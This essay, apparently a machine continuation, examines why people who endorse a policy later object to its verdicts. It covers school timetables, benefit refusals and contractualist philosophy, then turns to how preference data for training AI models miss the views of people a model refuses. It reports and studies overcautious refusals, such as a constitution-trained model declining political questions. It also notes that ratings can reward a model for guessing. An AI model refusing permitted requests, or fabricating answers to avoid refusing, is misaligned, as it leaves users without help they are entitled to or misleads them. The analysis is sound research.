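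San Francisco surveyed elementary school families and staff in spring 2022. A majority approved of the changes, according to *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the society that published the study. The press release gives the number surveyed as nearly 28,000, while the study, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* by Delarue, Lian and Martin, gives it as about 27,000.

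This may be the number of people the district invited rather than the number who answered. Patel's *Surprise?*, a student research poster about the survey, reports 6,304 responses, 531 of them without an answer to the satisfaction question. Response rates ranged from 10% to almost 50% at most schools and were lower at some. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), slightly better than neutral. Satisfaction was slightly lower at schools where more people answered, so unhappy families may have been more likely to reply, in which case the average understates approval.

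Satisfaction depended heavily on the time people got:

| Start time parents received | Average satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

If these three groups include nearly everyone who answered, the overall average of 3.26 implies that between 39% and 63% of them got their first choice. The majority who approved may therefore have been mostly people who got what they wanted. Parents who got their third choice were unhappy on average, even though officials used the same tools and process for everyone.

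However, the district asked about preferences only after the change. Some parents may have come to prefer the time they already had, and others may have picked a school for its hours. Both would make the effect of getting one's first choice look larger than it was.

### Why the two cities are hard to compare

Boston's officials, like people in San Francisco, compared many timetables before choosing one, and the cities differed in several other ways. Letting people explore the options therefore may not explain why San Francisco succeeded and Boston failed.

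| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | The district's own goals and costs | A state law with a deadline |
| Schools at the time | Open, with settled family routines | Teaching online before a full reopening |
| Evidence of opinion | A petition, meetings and letters | A survey sent by email |
| People who responded | Mostly those who objected | Families and staff at elementary and K-8 schools |
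| When they responded | Within two weeks, months before the planned change | About eight months after the change |

Under the law, San Francisco's officials could not simply keep the old times for older students, so opponents had less to gain from protesting. The closure also mattered because many families had to change their morning routines anyway. UVA Darden quotes Delarue calling it an opportunity to start with a clean slate.

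The two kinds of evidence are not comparable either. Nearly 9,000 signatures show that many people in Boston were angry, but not what share of families objected. A survey in Boston that week might have found a majority in favour, and a petition in San Francisco might have attracted thousands of parents who had got their third choice. The San Francisco district also invited only elementary and K-8 schools (kindergarten to eighth grade) to take part, which left out the high schools the law was meant to help (SFUSD, 2022).

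Timing may be the most important difference. San Francisco's parents had lived with the new hours for most of a school year, and those who could not manage them had had time to change schools or find childcare. Boston's parents were imagining a 7:15 start nine months away. Maggie Mancuso, who had three children at the Henderson and liked the earlier finish, told WBUR that other parents were panicking and that things would work out the following year. The city withdrew the timetable before it took effect, so her prediction was never tested.

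## Whether endorsing a policy commits a person to its verdicts

Roy Karp's objection to his daughter's start time did not conflict with the goals of Boston's new timetable. Another parent might have wanted high schools to start later, known that other schools would have to open earlier, and objected only because one of them was her child's. Both parents would reject the result of a policy whose aims they supported, but only the second seems to go back on a tradeoff she had accepted.

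### Two refused claimants

Suppose an automated system refuses 200 benefit claims, 50 of them wrongly. The officials it replaced would have wrongly refused 80. Nora and Joan know these figures and support the system, which then refuses them both. Before looking at her own papers, each should put the chance that her refusal was wrong at 25%.

Nora then finds a letter from her doctor whose dates suggest she was in the country when the system counted her as abroad. Suppose that 45 of the 50 wrongly refused claimants could find evidence this good, and so could 15 of the 150 rightly refused, perhaps because they had flown back for an appointment. Of the 60 people with such evidence, 45 were wrongly refused, so the chance that the system wrongly refused Nora rises to 75%.

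She can contest the refusal and still support the system. She supported it because she expected it to make 50 errors rather than 80, and the letter doesn't change either number. The refusal is probably one of the 50 errors she expected.

Joan has no new evidence and objects only because she lost. The chance that her refusal was an error is still 25%, and if she looks for evidence like Nora's and finds none, it falls to 5 in 140, or under 4%. She can regret losing the money without contradicting herself. But if losing were enough to make a refusal unfair, the 150 correct refusals would be unfair too, and she could not have supported any system that refuses anyone.

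Nora's conclusion depends on how good her evidence is, and people tend to judge fairness in their own favour. Suppose her only evidence was a strong feeling of being in the right, and that 45 of the wrongly refused claimants and 90 of the others felt the same. The chance that she was wrongly refused would then be 45 in 135, or 33%, hardly more than before.

### Disputing the rule and asking for an exception

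Nora disputes how the system applied the rule to her. The rule excludes people who live abroad, and she says she doesn't live abroad. She isn't questioning the rule itself, so her objection cannot conflict with her having endorsed it.

A person can also learn something about a rule from its verdicts, as people who had supported Ofqual's plans did from the A-level results. Anyone who withdrew her support because of what she learned changed her mind about the rule, but she would have had equally good reason to do so if all the lowered grades had belonged to strangers.

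Joan accepts that the rule is good, that it covers her and that the system probably has her facts right, but she doesn't want the rule applied to her. This is inconsistent unless she can point to a relevant difference between herself and the other people refused under it. For example, she may have been abroad to nurse a dying parent. If she would allow the same exception for any stranger in that position, she is proposing an amendment to the rule, and the agency should consider it as an amendment.

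People who endorse a rule seldom settle all its exceptions in advance. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, T. M. Scanlon (2025) says that moral principles are often only schemas. A promise normally settles what a person must do, but perhaps not when breaking it is the only way to help someone in serious need, and nobody can say beforehand exactly how serious the need must be. But if people could break a promise whenever that would do more good than keeping it, promises would be worthless. Similarly, Joan can argue for an exception for people nursing a parent, but an exception for everyone who needs the money would leave no rule.

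### What people would agree to without knowing their own position

If Joan's only objection is that she lost, her earlier approval may still seem to count against her. One explanation comes from John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that principles of justice are fair if people would choose them from behind a *veil of ignorance*. The people in this thought experiment do not know their class, race, sex, talents or even their values, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. They do know general facts about economics and psychology. Because they can't tailor the principles to suit themselves, they have to consider every position they might end up in.

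Rawls meant this as a test for the basic institutions of a society, but people can also apply it to a benefit check. Behind the veil, Joan would not know that the system refuses her, so she could not object on that ground, but she could still object that it leaves refused people with nothing to live on.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that the choosers would maximise average welfare, which favours the system with 50 errors over the officials with 80. Rawls thought they would be more cautious and give priority to whoever would be worst off. Cautious choosers would probably also want to know how long the 50 go without money and whether they can get it back.

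Rawls added a further condition, the *strains of commitment*. People should not agree to principles they are unlikely to keep if things turn out badly for them, since that would be bad faith. On this view, a foreseeable endorsement gap can count against a policy rather than against the people who object to it. A parent who knows she would fight a 7:15 start should not approve a timetable that might give her one. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, similarly requires that people still endorse any consensus on principles for AI once they have seen those principles in practice.

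The strongest reply is that people can find a loss hard to bear either because the policy is harsh or because they had grown used to an advantage. Under Boston's old timetable, some families already had the early starts and late finishes that others found intolerable under the new one. Rawls can answer that people behind the veil don't know what they have now, so they give no special weight to keeping it. They would compare the strain on those who lose under the new policy with the strain on those who lose under the old one. Counting protesters doesn't provide this comparison, because the count includes only people who object to the change.

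Respondents to an opinion poll also know their own circumstances, so they are not answering from behind a veil of ignorance. In the poll about data sharing to prevent fraud, everyone knew whether they were on benefits, and people on benefits were less likely to approve than the public as a whole.

### Why a hypothetical agreement does not bind

Even if Joan would have agreed behind the veil, it doesn't follow that she has to accept the result. Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

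Dworkin distinguishes between what is in a person's interest before an uncertain event and what turns out to be in her interest. Before a race, it may make sense to bet on a certain horse at certain odds, but the same bet at the same odds makes no sense after the horse has stumbled at the first turn. The fact that a choice was wise under uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to hold someone to it later, when everybody knows more, unless she actually made it. If she did place the bet, she can't get her money back just because the horse lost.

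Answering the pollster did not commit the Belfast claimant to the outcome as placing a bet would have. On Scanlon's account, a promise binds because the speaker knowingly gives an assurance that the other person wants and may rely on. The claimant gave the pollster her opinion, and HMRC did not rely on it when it started its check. The participants in the Hamburg experiment came closer to a commitment when they chose the algorithm, because they knew its decision could determine their pay.

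Her answer might still count as evidence. In another of Dworkin's examples, poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One of them refuses to throw in the hand because he is about to win. The others can say that he would have agreed to do so if they had raised the question before the game. This does not bind him, but it highlights that their solution is so obviously fair that only someone with a stake could reject it. Joan's earlier approval can serve as evidence in the same way, because it suggests that the policy looked fair to her before she had a refusal to resent. She can respond with an argument about the policy, but repeating that she lost is not enough.

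*Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark 2000) offers the best defence of hypothetical agreement, though Stark concedes that such agreement cannot justify force. If a man weeds a woman's garden unasked, he can't demand $25 on the grounds that she would have agreed to pay it. But a principle can be legitimate without everyone having to obey it. The government of Canada may be legitimate, although an American at home has no duty to follow its laws. What people would choose in ideal conditions can show that a principle is legitimate, but a state needs a further argument to justify making anyone comply.

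If Stark is right, the policy can be justified even though Joan never agreed to it, but its being justified is not enough to show that she must accept her refusal. The agency could appeal instead to a duty to support just institutions, which Rawls defended, but it would have to argue for that separately.

### Justifying a policy to the person it goes against

Scanlon's own theory holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would allow it, taking into account other people's reasons for wanting such a principle. The test depends on the reasons people have, not on their actual or imagined agreement, so neither a favourable poll nor a protest can settle it. An agency that meets the test can tell a claimant it has refused that it took her reasons "just as seriously as anyone else's".

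Scanlon's theory assesses principles rather than single acts because people need to know what they can rely on. Derek Parfit described a case in which Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. If only this transplant mattered, White would have the stronger complaint. But if organs always went to whoever would gain most, White could lose the new organ to another patient. Scanlon concludes that White probably can't reasonably reject a principle that lets people keep their organs.

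Some people might still prefer to live under the opposite rule, giving up their security in return for a claim on other people's organs. Scanlon thinks that either preference can be reasonable, and that choosing a rule for oneself is therefore different from choosing one for everyone. A claimant with savings might accept a higher risk of wrongful refusal in exchange for a decision within a day, while one without savings might reasonably prefer to wait a month for a more careful decision. The first claimant's sincere approval of the faster system, even for her own case, gives the second no reason to accept it.

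Risk is the most serious difficulty for this kind of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, the family of theories that includes Scanlon's, gives the example of Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver accidentally kills him. In hindsight, he would have been better off if driving had been banned, and his complaint against allowing it is stronger than any other individual's complaint about having to walk. Nearly every useful activity eventually kills someone. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that contractualists who refuse to add up benefits across people will have to forbid all action if they apply their principles to ordinary risky conduct.

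### Prospects beforehand and complaints afterwards

Many contractualists reply that Bob should judge the policy by his prospects before anyone knew the result (*ex ante*) rather than by his complaint afterwards (*ex post*). He would then accept a tiny risk of death in return for the benefits of driving. Nora and Joan could accept the benefit system for the same reason. The system wrongly refuses 5% of eligible claimants, while officials would have wrongly refused 8%, so every eligible claimant has better prospects with the system if its errors fall evenly.

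Judging by complaints afterwards gives a less helpful answer. If only the strongest individual complaint counts, the two options tie, because each leaves somebody wrongly refused. Scanlon now thinks it is a mistake to compare complaints only one against one. On the revised view, equal complaints cancel out. The complaints of the 50 people wronged by the system offset those of 50 of the 80 whom the officials would have wronged, and the remaining 30 complaints make the system the better option.

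A system's errors are seldom spread evenly across people. In an invented example, a system is often wrong about people who flew out but came home by road, because it has a record only of their outward flight.

| Eligible claimants | Refused by the system | Refused by officials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 who came home by road | 20 (40%) | 4 (8%) |
| 950 others | 30 (3%) | 76 (8%) |
| All 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 80 (8%) |

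The people who came home by road have a good objection even beforehand, because the system makes their own prospects five times worse. If one of them endorsed it because of the 5% average, she did not know what she was approving for herself. A similar case in the philosophical literature is Jeb, an Amish farmer under a flight path who gets no benefit from aircraft but might die if debris falls on him. One reply is that Jeb gains from a wider principle that lets everyone take small risks to pursue their own way of life. That reply is less convincing when the risk is a 40% chance of losing one's income.

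#### When the victim's fate is already fixed

The best argument for judging by prospects comes from the philosopher Johann Frick, whose view Rüger (2018) sets out and criticises in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless the government chooses one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. About a thousand children will die if the government picks the second, but it can truthfully say that it did what was best for each child, given what it knew.

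Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it because of cases like this one. A villain puts 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weak, and makes a bystander choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the weak box, the person inside dies. If he shoots at the other 25, the people in them are disfigured, which lowers the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. On Frick's view, if the bystander can see that Zeta is in the weak box, he must save her. If the boxes are opaque, he must let the person in the weak box die, because each hostage has better prospects when the villain shoots at that box (9.62 against 9.52). But it is hard to see why Zeta should die just because the glass is opaque.

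Steuwer (2021) proposes a compromise in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, on which the strength of a person's complaint depends on whether the victim's fate is already settled. Suppose that releasing a dust cloud over California would kill the one resident with a certain gene. Nobody knows who she is, but she is certain to die if officials release the dust, so she has a full complaint beforehand. If a truly random wheel would pick the victim instead, each resident has at most a tiny complaint beforehand. On this view, Zeta has a full complaint whether or not anyone can see her.

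A claimant who has already come home by road also has a strong complaint if the software is bound to misread her records, because she had no chance of escaping the error. If an agency picked claimants for suspension at random, each would have only a small complaint. This distinction has a drawback, though, because spinning the wheel is also certain to kill one person. Michael Otsuka, who devised both cases, thinks it would be better to make one known person lose a leg than to release the dust or spin the wheel, whereas Steuwer has to allow spinning the wheel.

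### The moral case for a right to contest

The argument from prospects itself supports letting people contest their verdicts. In a passage that Rüger quotes, Frick holds that officials can justify a risky policy to each person "given justifiable limits" on how much they must do to learn about her case. Before the system runs, finding out which 50 refusals will be wrong might take months, but once Nora has sent in her letter, somebody only has to read it. If the agency won't read it, it can no longer say that it did the best it could for her with the information it could reasonably get.

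Two ambulance policies devised by Frances Kamm, and described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrate a similar point. Many people would let a city's ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed. Far fewer would forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian, even if braking meant that five patients in the ambulance died. An agency that ignores Nora's letter because its system makes few errors overall resembles the driver who doesn't brake. The agency has less excuse than the driver, because reading a letter takes some staff time, while braking would lead to five deaths.

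People also have reason to want their responses to affect what happens to them. Suppose a city has to remove hazardous waste. If it warns residents, a few curious ones will climb the barriers, and more people will be hurt than if it removed the waste in secret. Contractualists still favour the warning, partly because secrecy would deny everyone the chance to protect themselves. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency should ask people for proof before it stops their payments, even if some eligible people ignore the letter and lose money they would have kept under a secret check.

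The main objection is the cost, particularly of appeals from people like Joan. If all 200 refused claimants ask for a review, officials check four claims for every error they correct. If the agency reviews only the 60 with new evidence, officials check four claims for every three errors they correct, but five eligible people without papers get nothing. The agency could reduce this problem by helping people find records or by checking some of the other 140 refusals at random. In any case, a right to contest is only a right to have someone consider the objection, and Joan would probably lose.

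### Which judgment deserves more weight

A person who approves of a policy in general usually has less at stake than someone who has just received an unfavorable decision under it, which makes her more impartial. But, like many supporters of the three-strikes law in Ohio, she may not have thought about the particular cases it covers. She may also be less impartial than she seems if she is confident that the policy will affect only other people.

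A refused claimant may know something that nobody else does, such as how she got home. This knowledge can matter more than any statistic in deciding whether the system got her case wrong. It is much weaker evidence of how often the system errs, and she has an obvious motive to think that it errs often. Her objection can still improve the policy if it reveals a type of case that the designers overlooked.

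Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium* addresses conflicts between general principles and convictions about particular cases. As Dworkin describes it, people go back and forth between the two and revise whichever seems less secure. Any conviction can be revised, and a set of convictions would be discredited if it turned out merely to keep one class in power. This applies equally to taxpayers who approve of strict checks on other people and to claimants who object only to their own refusals.

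Researchers can therefore test both judgments by changing what the person knows or has at stake. People who approve of the benefit check could read about travellers who come home by road and say whether they still approve. Refused claimants could say whether they would object if the same thing happened to a stranger. Nora's objection should still hold in that case, while Joan's probably would not. If both the approval and the objection persist, the disagreement is about the policy itself, and neither side can settle it by calling the other ignorant or biased.

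Always favoring either the general approval or the personal objection would have bad results. If the approval always prevailed, the agency could cite the poll to dismiss the claimant from Belfast and might never learn about the land border. If the objection always prevailed, one refused claimant could overturn any policy, even one that everybody, including her, had good reason to want.

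## What preference data for training AI models leave out

Developers who train AI models on human judgments also have to weigh general approval against personal objections, but approval is much easier to collect. A company can pay people to compare replies, or ask the public to vote on principles, before anyone has received a reply that matters to them. To learn about objections, it has to find people whose requests a model has refused and ask them what was wrong with the refusal.

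### Who judges and who gets the answer

Some of the data come from paid raters. HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, records such raters' choices between two replies. Training on these choices is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have trained more than 240 models with the dataset, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, by Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025). In one of its conversations, a user asks how to persuade a friend to become an atheist. The rater preferred a reply that steered the user towards how belief in God might benefit the friend over one that asked how the user wanted to persuade them.

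Anthropic paid for these conversations as training material, so probably no real friendship was at stake. A later user who does have such a friend may get the kind of reply the rater chose and have to live with the outcome, without having had a say in the choice. Anthropic largely let the raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, while OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, once selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers.

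Members of the public can also vote on principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 US adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable suggestions, which left 275 statements.

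A program then sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.72. This measure, *group-aware consensus*, stops a large group from outvoting a small one. The researchers put statements that scored at least about 0.723 into a constitution and used it to train a model.

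The voters would experience the outcome only if they later used this model and one of the principles affected their own request. Huang and colleagues paid other people at least $15.50 an hour to chat with two models at once and pick the better replies, but did not follow up with the voters. Some effects would have been hard to foresee from the statements alone. The constitution emphasised impartiality, and the model trained on it seems to have declined to answer political opinion questions more often than a comparison model did. Someone who voted for an unbiased chatbot may not have expected it to decline to answer her own question.

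OpenAI has asked the public about particular replies instead. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four replies to each prompt, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with that model about 80% of the time, though if agreement means putting two replies in the same order, random rankings would agree half the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

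These participants were not affected by the outcomes either, because OpenAI had made up the prompts. OpenAI inferred changes to the Spec from their rankings and explanations, without asking them to endorse the final proposals. In earlier pilots of about the same size, which OpenAI described in February 2025, people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour.

Users who rate their own conversations, for example with a thumbs-up button, are the only raters here whom the replies affect. They know whether a reply helped, although a rating given on the spot misses any later consequences. A user who leaves in annoyance may not rate at all. Ratings also leave out other people the reply affects. If a man asks a chatbot to find out where his former wife has moved, he may give a helpful answer a high rating, but she has no way to rate it.

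### Principles that leave the choice open

People who endorse a principle may still disagree with the replies it leads to, or find that it gives no reason to prefer one reply over another. To test how far principles determine concrete choices, Buyl and colleagues took the 21 example statements that Huang and colleagues had used to start their public vote. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare pairs of replies and judge which reply fitted each statement better, if either did. The pairs came from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

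In both datasets, each of the 21 statements favoured neither reply in more than half of the comparisons. In the method that Anthropic described for training Claude with a constitution, the model draws one principle at random each time it judges two replies. If it had used these statements to judge these replies, more than half of the draws would have produced a principle that did not help it choose.

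When at least one statement favoured a reply and none opposed it, human raters still chose the other reply 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in the general ratings of PKU-SafeRLHF. In another 15–20% of all comparisons, the statements conflicted, so the raters had to decide which mattered more. They most often favoured rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and seldom favoured being helpful or protecting free speech.

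These figures are weaker evidence of a gap between principles and choices than they seem. The raters had not endorsed the statements, and probably nobody would endorse all 21, because one puts the common good above individual preferences while another puts individual liberty above collective welfare. The figures also depend heavily on how GPT-4o read the statements. When the researchers asked GPT-4o just to pick the better reply, it went against its own reading less than 1% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% of cases in HH-RLHF.

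Even reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of the raters' choices from HH-RLHF predicted only about 75% of new ones. When the statements agreed with each other, they predicted 71%. The two figures come from different sets of comparisons, but they suggest that much of the mismatch comes from the ratings and would remain even with a better list of principles.

The principles do not settle trade-offs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. A voter can approve of both helpfulness and caution without deciding which should take priority when a patient asks about a dangerous dose. Similarly, respondents to Ofqual's consultation agreed with its aims more readily than with its method. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that leaving trade-offs unsettled is a basic feature of any alignment method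 built on principles, because general principles don't determine their own application.

Collecting choices instead has the opposite problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who interpret general rules in cases the rule-makers did not foresee. A judge gives reasons that later judges can use, but a rater may only click on a reply. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a single choice can have several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. The rater in the conversation about atheism may have wanted balance, disliked the idea of converting a friend or just found one reply more thoughtful. A developer who infers the wrong reason will apply it to requests the rater never saw.

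### Answers without an opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave what looked like random answers. They seemed to have no opinion but to have answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. If the Belfast claimant's approval of data sharing was a non-attitude, she had no opinion for her later objection to reverse.

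Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this idea to AI training. They distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A constructed preference is unstable but still reflects something the person cares about. They argue that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before working out how to combine them. Developers could check this by asking some people the same question twice, or by changing the wording or the order of the options.

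The argument holds even if non-attitudes are fairly rare, because most datasets give developers no way to spot them, since people seldom rate the same reply more than once. The argument also applies to votes on principles. Huang and colleagues let voters pass if they were unsure, which should have reduced the number of empty answers, but they did not ask the same voters again.

The data in the paper are less convincing than the argument. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which someone scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and reply were identical, they classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes. One person gave the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100 points. But the researchers selected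 these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% is not an estimate of how many ratings are non-attitudes.

The classification also depended on the subject. An inconsistent rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. Inconsistent ratings of a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model counted as a constructed preference. The clearest non-attitudes were about trivial exchanges, and questions about values mostly produced constructed preferences, so this evidence only weakly supports the claim that non-attitudes are common on the questions that matter most for alignment.

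The second dataset, PluriHarms, is better evidence that wording affects ratings. People rated how harmful various requests were, including three pairs in which both requests had the same meaning but different wording. In 71% of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

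Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters judged requests to be less harmful, by 13 points on average, and that leaving them out reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. They conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. Part of this may simply come from the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters will look consistent whether or not they have thought harder. Leaving out the less consistent raters could then replace a range of opinions with the strictest ones. The researchers say it is still unclear whether this would produce a better reward model.

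### The same kidney patients, two weeks later

Even people who have an opinion don't always give the same answer to the same question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, making 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with their details reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise them.

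Three of the six pairs were easy, and people in the second study gave their usual answer to these about 99% of the time. The other three were hard. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited longer and could work more hours afterwards. People in the second study gave their usual answer to the hard pairs 86–88% of the time. Across both studies, people gave a different answer to the hard pairs in about 10–18% of cases. Accidental clicks explain little of this, because participants in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

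A person who gives her usual answer 86% of the time is far from choosing at random. Someone who clicked at random between two options 20 times would match her own more frequent choice about 59% of the time. But most surveys ask only once, and if they asked the first person on two separate occasions, there is a 24% chance that her answers would differ (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with more people and eight facts about each patient. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These 404 changed their answers to the six repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, and least often when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. The analysis left out everyone who dropped out early or failed an attention check, so people in general may change their answers more often.

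The researchers also trained simple models to predict each participant's choices. The error rate was 5–16% higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones. Some participants seemed to have simplified their reasoning to rely on fewer facts, while others fluctuated without a clear pattern. A model should arguably follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but a record of choices alone doesn't show the cause.

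Unstable answers can also look like an endorsement gap. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people approve of a rule, and a month later 100 supporters and 100 opponents switch sides for no particular reason. Overall approval is still 70%, but a researcher who went back only to the original supporters would find that one in seven had turned against the rule, although none had received a decision under it.

### Approval from simulated adults

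Some researchers now ask AI models to play the part of survey respondents. Das, Leduc and Guha (2026), in *Conditional Endorsement*, did this for the national AI strategy that Canada released in June 2026. They built 3,200 personas from Canadian responses to an international survey of adult skills. They then had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, answer as each persona, rating 20 policies on six-point scales for how much the persona supported each policy and how likely it was to benefit them directly.

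For every policy, more than 95% of support ratings were in the upper half of the scale. Ratings of expected benefit varied widely, with 98.5% in the upper half for a reform of consumer privacy law but 0.4% for a policy on Indigenous leadership in AI. Among personas who had never used a digital device, 90.4% of support ratings but only 12.3% of benefit ratings were in the upper half.

Most of the low benefit ratings are not objections. A persona who wasn't Indigenous could welcome the leadership policy and correctly expect nothing from it, just as people can be glad that a hospital robot exists for others. None of the personas had received a decision, either. The study shows how much a single approval score can leave out, but it isn't evidence of how real Canadians would answer. Das and colleagues warn that the differences between personas may partly reflect the model's assumptions about people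 with few digital skills. Near-universal support for 20 different policies is also hard to believe, especially since critics had complained that the government introduced the strategy "without any public debate".

The result is relevant to preference data because developers also use AI models as a cheaper substitute for human raters. The decisions these models rate never affect them. If the models approve of almost every well-meant policy, a developer will learn very little from their approval.

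### When the model refuses

When a chatbot refuses a user's request, the user is the decision subject. The public seems to support at least some of the restrictions that lead to refusals. Huang and colleagues' constitution included principles against injuring people and against giving information without high confidence that it is valid. A statement's score was the product of the two opinion groups' rates of agreement. Neither rate can be lower than the product, so a statement that cleared the cut-off of 0.723 had the agreement of at least 72% of each group.

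Users often dislike the results. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (false answers made up by the model), and least satisfied when the model said it could not answer. They must have noticed something wrong with many of the hallucinations to rate them below genuine answers, but they still preferred them to refusals. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. A model trained only on such ratings would learn to guess when it doesn't know, which the voters' principle about confidence was meant to prevent.

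However, the voters and the users in this comparison were different people, and the reason for a refusal can affect how a user reacts. She may be annoyed when the model refuses because it lacks an answer, but insulted when it refuses for safety, because that can imply she has bad intentions.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of safety refusals, comes closest to measuring both sides of the gap in the same people. Participants said whether a model should refuse requests in each of several categories and also rated particular replies. Direct refusals got the worst ratings. Replies that complied with part of the request lowered ratings least compared with full compliance. The user's goal hardly affected participants' ethical judgments, but the kind of reply explained about 22% of the variation in them.

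The study therefore has both measures needed to detect an endorsement gap, but its main results are about how to refuse rather than how many people reject a refusal they had approved of in general. A direct test would take everyone who thought a model should refuse a certain category of request and count how many objected when it refused them. No published study appears to have done this with requests that people actually needed help with. The finding about kinds of reply complicates such a test. If people's views on what a model should do depend on what it has just done, asking about the general rule after a refusal will not show what they thought before.

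### Thirty-five objectors in a thousand

Even if developers measured objections perfectly, an average could hide them. Suppose that 1,000 people use a model with a certain safety rule, and that the model refuses 50 of them at least once because of it. If 35 of those 50 object and everyone else approves of the rule, only 3.5% of all users object, compared with 70% of those who were refused.

| Measure | Result |
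|---|---|
| Approval among all 1,000 | 96.5% |
| Average score, if approvers give 8 out of 10 and objectors give 2 | 7.79 |
| Group-aware consensus, if both opinion groups contain the same share of objectors | 0.93 |
| Approval among the 50 people refused | 30% |

The objectors lower the average score by only 0.21 points. The same average could come from 1,000 people who are all fairly content, so nobody could tell from it that most of the people who were refused were unhappy.

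Group-aware consensus protects minorities only if the sorting program puts them in a group of their own. The program sorts people by their votes on all the statements, so it may not group refused users together, since they may have little else in common. If it put the 35 in a separate group and none of them agreed with the rule, the rule's score would fall to zero. They could then veto any restriction, including one that protected everybody else.

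A reward model would have the same problem. If all 1,000 people chose between a refusal and an answer, and only the objectors chose the answer, the usual formula would score the refusal 3.3 points higher. If only the 50 users who were refused chose, it would score the answer 0.8 points higher. The developer would train the model to refuse in the first case and to answer in the second, even though each person's preference was the same in both.

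### Rules that should survive objections

A developer can reply that a safety rule may be justified despite these 35 objections. Someone who wants to silence a reactor's alarms will probably object when a model refuses to help, but that is no reason to help. The users refused under a safety rule are not a random sample, because some of them want what the rule is meant to withhold. The people who would suffer if the model complied are usually absent from the conversation and from the data.

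OpenAI made a similar point about its public input. Participants judged each reply in isolation, so they could favour a more permissive rule on erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the model. In its internal review, the company also weighed risks that could not be seen in the rankings, such as the risk that a permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier.

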